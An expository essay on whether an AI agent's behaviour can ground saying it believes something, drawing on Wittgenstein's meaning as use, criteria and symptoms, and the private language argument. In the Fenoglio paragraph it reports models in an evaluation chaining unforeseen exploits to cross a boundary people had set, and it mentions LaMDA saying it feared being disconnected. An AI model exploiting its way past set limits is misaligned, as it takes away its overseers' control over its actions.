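# Behavioural criteria for belief in AI systems: Wittgenstein's account of meaning as use and its limits

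## What the question asks

Behavioural criteria for belief are things a system says and does that would justify saying it believes something, whatever its internal workings. Philosophers long debated such criteria for other people, infants and animals, and mostly treated machines as curiosities. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief, most of the classic literature assumed that thermostats and chess computers could count as believers only on theories that require little more than the right behaviour. The entry adds that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, challenge that assumption. One defence of the behavioural approach starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), the Austrian-British philosopher who held that, in a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language.

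Suppose a user asks an AI agent to plan a long weekend in a city, from Saturday to Monday. The agent writes that the museum is closed on Mondays and books tickets for Sunday. When the user later proposes moving the visit to Monday, the agent replies that the museum will be shut that day. The question is whether the agent believes that the museum is closed on Mondays. If a human travel agent had done the same, hardly anyone would hesitate to say that they believed it.

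### Belief and its neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as, roughly, the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case or regard it as true. A believer need not hold the belief with conviction, be thinking about the matter at the time, have pondered it or feel any doubt. This differs from everyday English, where "I believe that" often signals faith or uncertainty. What a person believes is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* separates belief from desire by how each relates to the world. A belief is true or false depending on how things are, whereas a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied. If the museum turns out to be open on Monday, the belief that it is closed that day was mistaken, but the wish to visit that day could not be mistaken in that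 way. Beliefs also have typical causes and effects. They usually arise from evidence, they guide action, and people treat them as settled when reasoning.

Belief also comes in degrees, from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a degree of belief of 0.75 that it is open, and on the standard account should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. A person can have a high degree of belief in something without plainly believing it. Some philosophers think, for example, that a ticket-holder in a fair lottery may put her chance of losing at 0.9999 and still not believe that she will lose.

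Some of the disagreement over AI comes from these different uses of the word "belief". *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue by Jessica on a statistics blog, describes a talk on medical decisions by language models in which the audience objects to the word "beliefs". The speaker tries "subjective distributions", then "belief-like representation", then "pseudo-probability vectors", and the audience objects to each. The speaker means only a probability distribution, but the audience hears a claim about a mind. The museum question concerns belief in the plain sense of taking something to be the case, so it remains open even if a researcher stipulates a technical sense.

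Asserting something is different from believing it. People typically assert what they believe when conditions favour sincerity, but a liar asserts what he does not believe, and a Muscovite in 1937 could believe Stalin's purges wrong and keep quiet. Language models may not even make assertions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only given certain intentions, which these models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, the museum agent produced English words without telling the user anything, although the user could still learn something from them.

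Knowledge requires more than belief. The traditional analysis defines it as justified true belief, and most later accounts amend that definition but still treat knowledge as a kind of belief. If a museum began opening on Mondays last month, an agent may still believe that it is closed on Mondays, but cannot know it. Giving the right answer does not by itself show that an AI system takes the answer to be true, any more than it does for a printed timetable, though people commonly make this inference about AI.

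The distinction between belief and acceptance causes the most trouble. To accept a proposition is to treat it as settled for the sake of some task. Acceptance is more voluntary than belief and more closely tied to a particular practical setting. Bas van Fraassen gives the example of a scientist who builds research on a theory without thinking it literally true. In Michael Bratman's example, a man believes that his ladder is stable but does not accept it until he has checked, because a fall would be so harmful. If the user had opened the conversation with the instruction "assume the museum is closed on Mondays", the agent might have written the same sentence, bought the same tickets and made the same correction. Belief and acceptance look alike while the agent is working on the trip, so an observer has to tell them apart by what the agent does when the instruction no longer applies.

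### Three senses of "ground"

To attribute a belief is to say that someone or something believes a given thing. The claim that behaviour grounds such an attribution has two readings. On the evidential reading, behaviour is evidence of belief, as a wet pavement is evidence of rain. On the constitutive reading, belief consists in behaviour, or in a readiness to behave: believing that the museum is closed on Mondays just is being ready to say so, to plan around it, to show surprise at finding it open on one, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers normally grant that acting as though something is so is fairly good evidence of believing it, but they disagree about whether an overall disposition to act that way is "tantamount to believing" it.

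The encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, though nobody knows what goes on in his head. On the constitutive reading, the attribution would still be correct if we discovered that he had no real brain, but someone who treats his conduct only as evidence of belief might have to withdraw it.

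The criterial reading is about the word "believes". On this reading, part of learning the word is learning that conduct of this sort is a good reason to apply it. Suppose someone watched the human travel agent state the claim, plan bookings around it and correct a client about it, and then asked what any of that had to do with believing. That person would have shown a poor grasp of the word.

These claims are independent enough that each needs its own argument. For example, behaviour could be evidence of belief without constituting it. Many philosophers hold that a belief is a representation stored in the mind which plays a certain role there. They can treat behaviour as excellent evidence of a belief while denying that the belief is the behaviour. Results about language models leave the same possibility open. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred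 a single number from some of a model's answers about a case, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's other answers and decisions about that case. The predictions were good for highly capable models, but they explicitly say that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything.

Constitution does not entail the criterial claim either. Water consists of H2O, yet people used the word "water" competently for centuries without knowing that. Similarly, belief could consist in a pattern of dispositions without that being part of what "believes" means. A good reason for using a word can also lapse when we learn more. If the human travel agent turns out to have been reading lines for a training film, the reason for saying that she believed them is gone, although she said and did exactly the same things. If the belief had consisted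 in those sayings and doings, it could not have disappeared when the script was discovered.

The difference between evidential and criterial grounding matters most for machines. Ordinary evidence depends on having observed that two things occur together, and nobody has an independent record of language models' beliefs to compare with their behaviour. Anyone who treats the museum agent's conduct as evidence of belief must therefore rely on a theory of belief or on an analogy with people. A criterial reason doesn't require such a record. However, people learned the word "believes" among other people, and the reasons they learned for applying it may not carry over to machines.

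A recent argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, reported by Millière and Buckner (2026) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, comes close to the criterial reading. It starts from the reliable everyday practice of recognising acts such as answering a question. People apply that practice to language models and say, literally, that the model answered. Cappelen and Dever argue that this gives a strong initial justification for saying so, and that the justification extends to beliefs and intentions, since nothing can answer a question without a background of both. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reason in the opposite direction. They start from the absence of the right intentions and conclude that the outputs mean nothing, in which case the model produced only something that passes for an answer. The disagreement is over whether everyday practice or the doubt about intentions should give way,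 and appealing to the practice again will not settle it.

### Language models, agents and their behaviour

A language model is an artificial neural network made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The network takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, an algorithm runs through text from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words, and gradually adjusts the weights so that the token that actually follows gets a higher probability. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers tune it on sample conversations and on human rankings of its replies until it behaves like an assistant. The model produces an answer by predicting one token at a time, adding each to the text and using the longer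 text as its next input.

The fact that a language model predicts words does not settle whether it has beliefs. Millière and Buckner call the inference from word prediction to a lack of belief the redescription fallacy. Anyone who makes it ignores posttraining and mistakes the training objective for a full account of what the system does. Rejecting the inference is not an argument that the models do have beliefs.

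An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, an ordinary program carries it out (a search, say, or a ticket purchase), and the result is added to the text from which the model continues. An agent's behaviour includes its answers, its tool calls and the written reasoning that many current models produce before they reply. Written reasoning counts as behaviour because the model generates it token by token like everything else it writes, even though it can look like a view of the inside. The model's internals are its weights, which normally stay fixed through a conversation, and its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a particular text. Some objections to machine belief rest only on how developers built and trained the system, which is separate from both its behaviour and its internal state.

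### Which thing would be the believer

"The agent" might refer to the network itself, defined by its weights, to one running conversation, or to the character that the network presents in the conversation, such as the courteous travel assistant. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) survey these candidates and several more in *Where is the Mind?*

The network is a poor fit for many beliefs because it is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation and produces very different behaviour in different settings. The hardware is a poor fit too, since a provider may process one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip serves many conversations at once. These difficulties lead philosophers to consider the running conversation instead. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to virtual entities bound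 to conversation threads, and credits these entities with "quasi-beliefs". His threads persist even when a service switches models partway through a chat. Beckmann and Butlin would say that such a switch ends one candidate believer and starts another, because the network's attention mechanism carries rich information from earlier tokens to later ones only while the same model is running. Jonathan Birch rejects all these views because he finds too little connection between successive steps for anything to last through them. He calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion.

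Characters are harder to define. One could count a character separately in each conversation, or count it once across all of a model's conversations. Both options require characters to be fairly distinct and stable inside the network. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence for this as preliminary. It also cites experiments that test whether models can adopt each of six boundaries for an AI self (weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, and the system with its surrounding scaffolding) and whether doing so changes their behaviour.

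The choice can change the answer about the museum. If the agent found the opening hours on the museum's website, they are in that conversation's text, and another conversation with the same network may not contain them. If the hours came from training, many conversations may share them. Smolin and Wilder measured a related effect. They had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about the same case in five separate runs, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each run. Roughly half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which run came before. Conversations that begin from the same weights and facts can therefore produce different answers, although answers from one run still helped to predict answers from another. For the museum, the running conversation is the natural candidate, if only because the sentence, the booking and the correction all occur there.

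### Wittgenstein's periods and works

Wittgenstein was born in Vienna and studied at Cambridge under Bertrand Russell before the First World War. In 1921 he published the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, in which he traced philosophical problems to misunderstandings of the logic of language and claimed to have solved the major ones. It was the only philosophy book he published in his lifetime, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889—1951)*. He then left philosophy for some years and spent part of that time as a village schoolteacher.

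Wittgenstein returned to Cambridge in 1929, and his views changed quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* describes this "middle" period, which lasted until about 1936, as a rejection of dogmatic philosophy, including the *Tractatus*. His ideas from this period survive mostly in lecture notes, conversations and dictations. The most important of these for the word "believes" is the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in 1933–34. The later period produced the *Philosophical Investigations*, which he worked towards in his seminars of the 1930s and 1940s. His editors published it in 1953, two years after his death.

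The dates matter when someone quotes Wittgenstein on criteria or meaning, because a remark he dictated to a class in 1933 may not be one he would have kept in the *Investigations*. They also mean that he never encountered a machine that could hold a conversation. Later readers who give a verdict on the museum agent in his name are extending his work, and they have to show that what he wrote about people supports that verdict.

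## Meaning as use

Most attempts to connect Wittgenstein with AI begin from the idea that meaning is use. The idea started in the *Blue Book*, where Wittgenstein turns from the question of what a word's meaning is to the question of what an explanation of its meaning looks like. He compares this to asking how we measure a length when we want to know what length is. When we try to say what meaning, length or the number one is, we feel that we ought to point at something, but find nothing to point at. Wittgenstein thinks this happens because we expect a noun to name a thing. Explanations of meaning are much easier to find, since people give them every day, and the meaning is whatever they explain.

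Wittgenstein imagines someone explaining the word "tove" by pointing to a pencil and saying "this is tove". The learner might take "tove" to mean pencil, round, wood, one or hard. To find out how a learner has taken a word such as "banjo", Wittgenstein suggests ordering him to pick a banjo from a group of things. If he picks one, he has interpreted the word correctly. If he picks another stringed instrument, he has taken it to mean "stringed instrument". Often the learner just chooses, without the separate, earlier act of interpreting that we are inclined to suppose took place.

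Wittgenstein argues that words do not get their meaning from mental images. On the view he opposes, a person who is told to fetch a red flower must carry a red image in his mind and compare flowers with it. Wittgenstein replaces the image with a chart that pairs colour words with coloured squares. If the image gave the word "red" its meaning, the chart should do so equally well. But a painted square beside a written word is only another sign, and someone still has to know how to use it. Wittgenstein also points out that a person can obey the order "imagine a red patch" without first imagining a red patch as a pattern to follow. He concludes that if anything is the "life of the sign", it is its use.

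His main example is a trip to the grocer with a slip of paper that reads "six apples". The grocer finds the shelf label that matches the word "apple", then counts to six, taking a fruit from the shelf and putting it in a bag at each number. This description is complete without any mention of what passes through the grocer's mind. It also shows that the two words are used quite differently, since the grocer matches "apple" to a label but counts with "six", and never has to find an object called six. Wittgenstein calls simple uses of signs like this one language-games, and thinks we can build up our complicated ways of speaking from them by gradually adding new forms.

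The grocer illustrates a broader claim in the *Blue Book*, that thinking is essentially operating with signs, whether with the hand, on paper, or with the mouth. A language model operates with signs and does little else, but Wittgenstein puts off the question "Could a machine think?", which he raises in the same pages. He only compares it with the question whether a machine can have toothache. Someone who says that a machine can't have toothache is stating a logical impossibility, not reporting that no machine has had one so far, so building a better machine would not make it possible. The grocer example does not settle whether "thinks" resembles "has toothache" in this respect.

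### From calculus to practice

The standard statement of the view is in §43 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (fourth edition, 2009). For "a large class of cases of the employment of the word 'meaning'", "though not for all", Wittgenstein explains the word this way: "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". He then notes that people sometimes explain the meaning of a name by pointing to its bearer. The remark is therefore advice on how to explain the word "meaning", with a stated limit. Readers who shorten it to "meaning is use" drop that limit, and some treat the result as a general theory.

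Wittgenstein argues mainly against the idea that a word means the thing it stands for. He points out that when Mr N.N. dies, his name keeps its meaning, since otherwise the sentence "Mr N.N. is dead" would make no sense. He compares words to the tools in a toolbox, where a hammer, a ruler and a pot of glue have little in common, and to the handles in the cab of a locomotive. The handles look alike because they are all made to be gripped, but they work different things, such as a crank, a switch, a brake and a pump. Verbs can mislead us in the same way. "Believes" looks like "writes" or "digests", so it is easy to assume that it must name some process going on in the believer.

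In the best-known language-game of the *Investigations*, a builder calls out words such as "slab" and "pillar", and an assistant brings the stones. In an expanded version, the builder gives orders such as "d–slab–there" while showing a colour sample and pointing to a place. The assistant carries one slab of that colour to the place for each letter of the alphabet up to "d". Wittgenstein extends the term "language-game" to "the whole, consisting of language and the activities into which it is woven". A description of what "slab" means in this game has to include the stones and the carrying.

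Wittgenstein's earlier account emphasised inference. *Meaning as Use, Application, Employment, Purpose, Usefulness* (De Queiroz, 2025) quotes a 1932 manuscript in which he says that the sense of a sentence is its role in "the calculus", a system of signs with rules for passing from one to another, as in arithmetic. On this view, the sense of "the museum is closed on Mondays" lies in which sentences follow from it and which it follows from. The builders' game has no inferences, only orders and the actions that carry them out.

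Commentators often describe this as a move from language as a calculus to language as a practice. De Queiroz objects that Wittgenstein never abandoned the calculus and that he tied meaning to use and purpose from the start. In a notebook entry of October 1914, Wittgenstein already wrote that to recognise the sign we must attend to its use, and in a manuscript of 1929–30 he asked whether the sense of a sentence is its purpose. These remarks show that his interest in use is older than the usual account allows. The evidence that he kept the calculus is weaker. The remarks that mention it most directly come from the early 1930s, whereas those from 1946 and 1949 concern usefulness, language-games and the consequences of saying something. His emphasis, at least, changed, and the change matters for language models. If a sentence gets its sense from its place in a calculus, a system that has learned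 which sentences follow from which has most of what it needs, but it may be missing a good deal if "slab" gets its meaning from building and the system has only read about building.

### Two senses of "use"

A lexicographer who counts how often "closed" comes before "on Mondays" is studying use in a statistical sense, which covers which words occur together, in what order and how often. Wittgenstein's sense of use includes purposes, mistakes and consequences. An assistant who brings a pillar when the builder calls "slab" has made a mistake, and the wall will be worse as a result. In the manuscript of 1929–30 that de Queiroz quotes, Wittgenstein already says that the natural history of a word's use does not concern logic.

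Pretraining captures statistical use directly. Each token in the training text costs the model a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it had given that token, and training lowers the average penalty. Suppose that "the museum is closed on" continues with "Mondays" 60 times out of 100, with "Tuesdays" 30 times and with "Sundays" 10 times. The average penalty is

−(0.6 log *p*(Mondays) + 0.3 log *p*(Tuesdays) + 0.1 log *p*(Sundays)),

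and it is lowest when the three probabilities are exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model does best by matching the frequencies. A longer context, which might include the name of the museum and the year, makes the relevant frequencies much more specific, and this is why prediction can teach a model so much.

The pretraining penalty does not distinguish between what is true and what people usually write. If a museum began opening on Mondays last month but a hundred old guidebooks list it as closed that day, pretraining on those guidebooks rewards the old answer. A visitor who finds the museum open on a Monday has a reason to correct the guidebook.

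Text records a good deal of practice, because people write down their corrections, their reasons and what happened next. To predict what follows "no, that's wrong, they open on Mondays now", a model has to learn what normally counts as a correction and how people respond to one. But the mistakes in these records are other people's, so a model could learn that people say "sorry, my mistake" without anyone ever having corrected the model. Posttraining comes closer to correction, because people rank the model's own replies.

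The *Blue Book* gives little support to the objection that this is mere conditioning rather than teaching. Wittgenstein distinguishes teaching that drills a learner to respond correctly to "yellow" from teaching that supplies a rule, such as a colour chart, which the learner then consults. The drill is only a cause of what the learner does later. Wittgenstein even says that someone could conceivably understand and obey orders without having been taught the language. How a speaker acquired a word therefore matters less than what the speaker can now do with it.

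Agents can do more with words than a model that only chats. An agent with a shopping account can follow the grocer's procedure almost step by step. It reads "six apples", matches "apple" to a product label, enters the quantity and pays. If it orders pears instead, the customer sends them back. In the museum case, the word "closed" affected which day the agent bought tickets for. In such cases, a model's words have consequences outside the text, and other people can find fault with them.

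Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts all of this but denies that it makes the model a participant. He thinks three conditions hold in every exchange between a person and a language model: only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people bear responsibility for what follows, and an output counts for something only if a person takes it up. On his view, an agent carries out human purposes by delegation. He applies this view to an incident disclosed in July 2026, in which models in an OpenAI evaluation chained together unforeseen exploits to reach their goal. He calls this unsupervised execution because people had set the goal, the permissions and the boundary that the models crossed.

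The condition about correctness does little to set the human grocer apart, since he doesn't decide what counts as six apples either, and a customer can correct him. But he can take the blame and lose the customer, so the distinction rests mostly on responsibility. The condition about uptake leads Fenoglio to hold that messages between machines have no communicative standing if nobody ever reads them or acts on them, whatever they bring about. This has an odd result if two robots play the builders' game overnight on an empty site. One emits "slab", the other brings a slab, and by morning they have built half a wall, yet Fenoglio would call this signal processing. Wittgenstein's description of the roles in the game fits the robots well enough, but his builders are people, and he adds that to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life. His text therefore doesn't settle whether the robots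 are communicating.

Fenoglio also says that no behaviour could show that a system, however capable, has undertaken a commitment, because undertaking one depends on the system's position in a practice of mutual assessment. If so, his argument concerns who is answerable for a statement, and belief does not obviously require answerability. A man who sees rain through the window believes that it is raining even if he tells nobody and commits himself to nothing.

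### The model's words and our word "believes"

We can ask what "closed" means in the museum agent's message, and what "believes" means in our own sentence "the agent believes that the museum is closed on Mondays". The idea of meaning as use applies to both questions. People often confuse them, but their answers are independent. Meaningful words are not enough for belief, since a notice on the museum door that reads "closed on Mondays" has a meaning, but nobody thinks that the notice believes anything. They are not necessary either, since a dog waiting by the door may believe that its owner is about to come home, though it has no words. Only an account of "believes" bears directly on whether we may attribute a belief to the agent.

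Much of the debate concerns whether the model's words mean anything, so the question is still worth settling. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the outputs mean nothing because the right intentions are missing. One could reply by comparing the agent's message to the notice on the door. "Closed" has a role in English, the user reads the agent's message as English, and she changes her plans because of it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a person wrote the notice and meant it, whereas nobody composed the agent's sentence.

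Wittgenstein asks what makes "Bring me a slab" four words when a builder says it, since a foreigner who had often heard the order might take it for one long word meaning "building stone". He answers that the builder's language contains other sentences, such as "Bring him a slab" and "Bring two slabs", with which the order contrasts. The builder need not have these in mind as he speaks. A recorded announcement has no such alternatives, but a language model can produce them and respond differently to each. That is a good reason to say that the model uses the words as words of English. It doesn't show that the model intends to tell anyone anything, so we can still doubt that it makes assertions even if we accept that its words have meaning.

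A different argument that AI systems don't mean what they say appeals to rules. *Wittgenstein and LaMDA* (Gardavski, 2022) discusses LaMDA, the Google chatbot that became famous after an engineer reported its answers about its feelings. Even if LaMDA says it fears being disconnected from the electricity, Gardavski argues, it doesn't understand the word "fear". His reason is that people follow rules that depend on context and that a community can change, while a computer follows rigid rules that programmers gave it in advance. He uses Alan Turing's model of a computer, which has a store, a unit that carries out operations and a table of instructions.

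This is a poor description of how a language model handles words. Programmers wrote the training algorithm and the arithmetic that the network performs, but none of them wrote a rule for "fear". The network's handling of the word came out of training and varies with the surrounding text. Gardavski could point out that the fixed weights determine the probability of every next token, but they do so by rules of arithmetic, and his contrast was between kinds of rules for using words. He also quotes Wittgenstein's remarks on how a machine's movements can seem completely determined beforehand. In that passage Wittgenstein is describing how we use a machine, or a drawing of one, as a symbol of a way of moving. When we predict what an actual machine will do, Wittgenstein says, we remember that its parts can bend, break or melt. So the passage does not support the claim that real machines can only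 do what someone laid down for them. Gardavski has a stronger point when he says that speakers can change the standards for a word together and that a computer cannot. But that is again a point about taking part in a community, and he grants that machines are "part of those games" in which people interpret their work.

The *Blue Book* has a useful parallel for our own word "believes". A water diviner says he feels in his hand that there is water three feet under the ground. He insists that we understand him, since we know what "feel" and "three feet under the ground" mean. Wittgenstein replies that the diviner has combined familiar words in a way that still needs explaining, though he doesn't accuse him of lying or talking nonsense. The diviner's statement would be clear if he had learned to estimate depths by digging whenever he had a certain feeling and comparing the feeling with the measurement.

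"The agent believes that the museum is closed on Mondays" also puts familiar words into a new combination. We can know what "agent" means and how "believes" works for people without knowing how to use the whole sentence. We need to say what would count for and against it, and what follows if it is true. The fact that people often say such things about chatbots doesn't help, because it shows only how common the sentences are, and people could be saying them as a joke, as shorthand or by mistake.

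### The argument from use to belief

The best-known Wittgensteinian case for machine belief runs the two topics together. It has four steps:

1. The meaning of a word is its use.
2. Language models use words as we do.
3. So language models mean and understand what they say.
4. So language models believe what they say.

Defenders of machine understanding usually argue for the first three roughly as follows. Wittgenstein treated understanding as a public skill, rather than the private state earlier philosophers had taken it to be. Language models learn from a vast record of human language-games, and each word they predict is a move in one. The word "king" gets its place in the network from its relations to "queen", "man" and "ruler", and a reply that fits its context shows that the model has mastered the game. Asking for some inner experience as well ignores Wittgenstein's example of the beetle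 in the box, in which everyone has a box that nobody else can look into and calls what is inside a "beetle". The word has a use even though the contents might differ, so the contents cannot give it its meaning. Such defences often stop at understanding, but the step to belief then looks small, since a system that means and understands "the museum is closed on Mondays" seems to be telling us what it thinks.

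We can grant that meaning is use for words like "museum" and "closed", which surely belong to the large class in §43. The claim that models use words as we do is harder to defend. In Wittgenstein's remark, "use" means a role in a practice, but successful prediction and the position of "king" among its neighbours are evidence of statistical use. If "use" means statistical regularity throughout the argument, the argument no longer starts from anything Wittgenstein held. If it means a role in a practice, the claim about models needs other evidence, such as orders that an agent fills and mistakes that it corrects. Some of this evidence exists for agents that shop and book tickets, so the claim is easier to defend for them than for a network that has only been pretrained.

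Using a few words correctly is not enough to show understanding. A tourist can read a Hungarian sentence aloud from a phrasebook and get the right dish without understanding what he said. He can't rephrase the sentence, answer questions about it or notice when someone misuses it. Current language models can often do all of these things, and Wittgenstein's discussion of the banjo gives us reason not to demand a hidden act of interpretation behind them. If understanding is an ability, there is a fair case that models have a good share of it. The beetle example adds less to this case than its admirers suppose, because it shows only that a private object doesn't fix the meaning of the word "beetle", not that whatever talks like someone with a beetle has one.

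Even in people, understanding a sentence does not imply believing it. A liar who says that the museum is closed on Mondays means and understands those words, since he is using them to deceive, but he does not believe them. A lawyer can state the other side's case accurately, and a translator can render a sentence that she thinks is false. Anyone who understands "the museum is closed on Mondays" also understands "the museum is not closed on Mondays", but to believe one is to accept it over the other. The museum agent could write a competent notice announcing either, so if competence with the words were enough for belief, it would believe both.

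Adding the premise that models speak sincerely does not repair the argument, because to speak sincerely is, roughly, to say what one believes, so the premise assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. A better repair uses Cappelen and Dever's point about answering questions. Perhaps nobody can understand "museum" without believing a fair number of things about museums, for instance that they are places people visit. If so, a system that understands anything must believe something. It still doesn't follow that it believes this museum is closed on Mondays, because a person can understand the word and have no idea about the opening hours. Buying tickets for Sunday and objecting when the user proposed Monday are what suggested that the agent took a side.

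## Criteria and symptoms

The Sunday tickets and the objection to Monday looked like reasons for saying that the museum agent believed something. Wittgenstein used the notion of a criterion to try to explain what kind of reason conduct can give. He introduced it in the *Blue Book* with the example of angina, an old name for a throat infection, which he supposes medicine defines as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who diagnoses angina because she found the bacillus in the patient's blood has given the criterion, which he also calls the "defining criterion". If she points to the patient's inflamed throat instead, she has given a symptom, something that experience has shown to coincide with the bacillus. "Everyone with this bacillus has angina" therefore only restates the definition, while "Everyone with an inflamed throat has angina" is a hypothesis that blood tests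 could refute.

Just before this, Wittgenstein discusses toothache. We learned to say that people have toothache partly because someone pointed out how such people behave, for example that they hold their cheeks. Suppose an observer then finds that a red patch appears on the cheek whenever a person behaves like this. She can now treat the patch as a sign of toothache and cite the past cases as her reason. But if someone asks how she knows that a man who holds his cheek has toothache, she has no such record to cite. She might answer that she holds her own cheek when she has toothache, but she couldn't say why his behaviour should go with toothache just because hers does. Here, Wittgenstein says, "we strike rock bottom" and have come down to conventions. Adding that people who hold their cheeks say they have toothache when asked doesn't help, because that only connects holding one's cheek with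 uttering certain words.

The line between criteria and symptoms is often unclear in practice. According to Wittgenstein, most people could say which was which only by making an arbitrary decision on the spot. Doctors use the names of diseases without ever deciding which signs are criteria and which are symptoms, and they readily redefine a disease by what used to be one of its symptoms. Wittgenstein doesn't regard this as a defect, since we didn't learn language by strict rules.

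In §354 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein warns that this unclarity makes it look as if there were only symptoms. We learn from experience that it rains when the barometer falls, and it can seem that we learn in just the same way that it rains when we feel wet and cold and have certain visual impressions. People defend this view by pointing out that such impressions can deceive us. Wittgenstein replies that they deceive us about rain in particular because of a definition. Suppose a woman steps outside under a neighbour's garden sprinkler and thinks it is raining. Her mistake is about rain, rather than snow or thunder, because water falling on one's head is the sort of thing we call rain. So the fact that we can be wrong about rain doesn't show that feeling wet is related to rain in the way a falling barometer is.

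### Why an inner process needs outward criteria

Wittgenstein's best-known remark on the subject is §580 of the *Investigations*: "An 'inner process' stands in need of outward criteria." The quotation marks around "inner process" are his, and the remark comes in a discussion of states such as expecting and hoping. He says that to understand what kind of state expectation is, we have to ask what counts as a criterion for someone being in it.

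In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein describes a case in which A expects B to come to tea between four and half past. A sees B's name in his diary, prepares tea for two, wonders whether B smokes, puts out cigarettes, and starts to feel impatient towards half past four. Wittgenstein says that we call all of this expecting B, and that we would use the same words for endless other ways the afternoon could have gone. These cases have overlapping similarities but no single feature in common, so we could not find out whether A expects B by looking for one particular feeling in him. Even silent speech has outward criteria. We say that a man said something to himself based on what he tells us and the rest of his behaviour, and Wittgenstein adds that we say it only of someone who can talk in the ordinary sense.

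One argument for §580 follows from the definition of a symptom. Suppose a researcher finds a red patch in 48 out of 50 cases of toothache. To count the 50 cases, she must have identified each toothache without relying on the patch. If she relied on swollen gums, someone must earlier have found that swollen gums go with toothache, and must have identified toothache in some other way. This series can't go on for ever, so it has to begin with something that counted as a reason for saying "toothache" before anyone had observed a correlation.

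Wittgenstein has two objections to the obvious reply that the series begins with one's own case. On this reply, I feel my toothache, notice that I hold my cheek, and infer that other people who hold their cheeks feel the same. He objects that this generalises "so irresponsibly" from a single instance. His deeper objection is that I could not give the word "toothache" its meaning from my own case alone.

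The argument for this is the private diary of §258. To record a recurring sensation, a man writes "S" in a calendar on each day he has it. Wittgenstein stipulates that only the man can know what "S" refers to, and that the sensation has no natural expression, such as a wince, that would let anyone else learn the word. The man cannot define "S" in words, so he concentrates on the sensation as he writes the letter, as if he were pointing to it inwardly. A definition is supposed to fix how a sign is used later, so he must be able to remember the connection between the sign and the sensation correctly the next time. But nothing separates remembering it correctly from merely seeming to, and Wittgenstein concludes that "here we can't talk about 'correct'".

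Public words depend on memory too, but a memory of what a public word names can be right or wrong. If two friends name a tree and both forget the next day which tree it was, there is still a tree that they named, and a photograph or a passer-by could correct them. Readers who take this to be a worry about bad memory miss that difference. Wittgenstein makes the contrast with a railway timetable. Someone who is unsure when a train leaves may try to picture the page of the timetable, but this is a check only because the picture can match or fail to match the real page. Otherwise, he says, it would be like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

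Wittgenstein then gives "S" a use. The man discovers that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S", so he can now report a rise without an instrument. It no longer matters whether he has recognised the same sensation each time, because his reports would be just as good if he always got it wrong. Wittgenstein compares the supposed mistake to a knob that looks as if it adjusts a machine but is only an ornament.

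The beetle in the box applies the same reasoning to a whole community. Everyone has a box containing what they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's. The contents could change constantly, or a box could be empty, and the word "beetle" would still have its use, so it can't be the name of the thing in the box. Wittgenstein concludes that if we think of sensation words on the model of "object and name", the object drops out as irrelevant. He is rejecting the model that would have this consequence, though readers who leave out the "if" take him to be saying that sensations don't matter.

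Wittgenstein's private language argument and his beetle in a box count against the view that "believes" names something only the believer can inspect. If it did, no child could have learned the word from adults. But these arguments concern things that are private in principle, and a network's internals are not. Anyone with access to the network can record its activations, check the results with a colleague and discover their own mistakes. The beetle is therefore no reason to ignore what happens inside a language model, although people sometimes cite it as one.

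### Why he denied being a behaviourist

In philosophy, behaviourism is roughly the view that statements about minds mean the same as statements about behaviour and readiness to behave. Someone who demands outward criteria for every inner process can easily sound like a behaviourist. In §§304–308 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein has an imagined opponent accuse him of behaviourism.

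Wittgenstein's opponent asks him to admit that pain-behaviour with pain differs from pain-behaviour without it. Wittgenstein answers, "What greater difference could there be?" The opponent complains that he nevertheless keeps treating the sensation itself as nothing. Wittgenstein replies that the sensation is "not a Something, but not a Nothing either", and that he rejects a picture of how the word "pain" works. He treats memory in the same way. To deny that there is a mental process of remembering would be to deny that anyone ever remembers anything, which would be absurd. He does deny that the picture of an inner process gives us the right idea of how we use the word "remember". When the opponent asks whether he is a behaviourist in disguise who thinks that everything except behaviour is a fiction, Wittgenstein replies that if he speaks of a fiction, it is a grammatical one.

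In §308 Wittgenstein diagnoses how the dispute over behaviourism begins. We talk of mental processes and states and leave their nature undecided, supposing that we may learn more about them some day. Wittgenstein thinks this seemingly harmless step already commits us to a view of what learning more would be like, and he compares it to the unnoticed move in a conjuring trick. The behaviourist and his opponent have both taken this step. They agree that "pain" would have to name a hidden process if it named anything, and then argue about whether the process exists.

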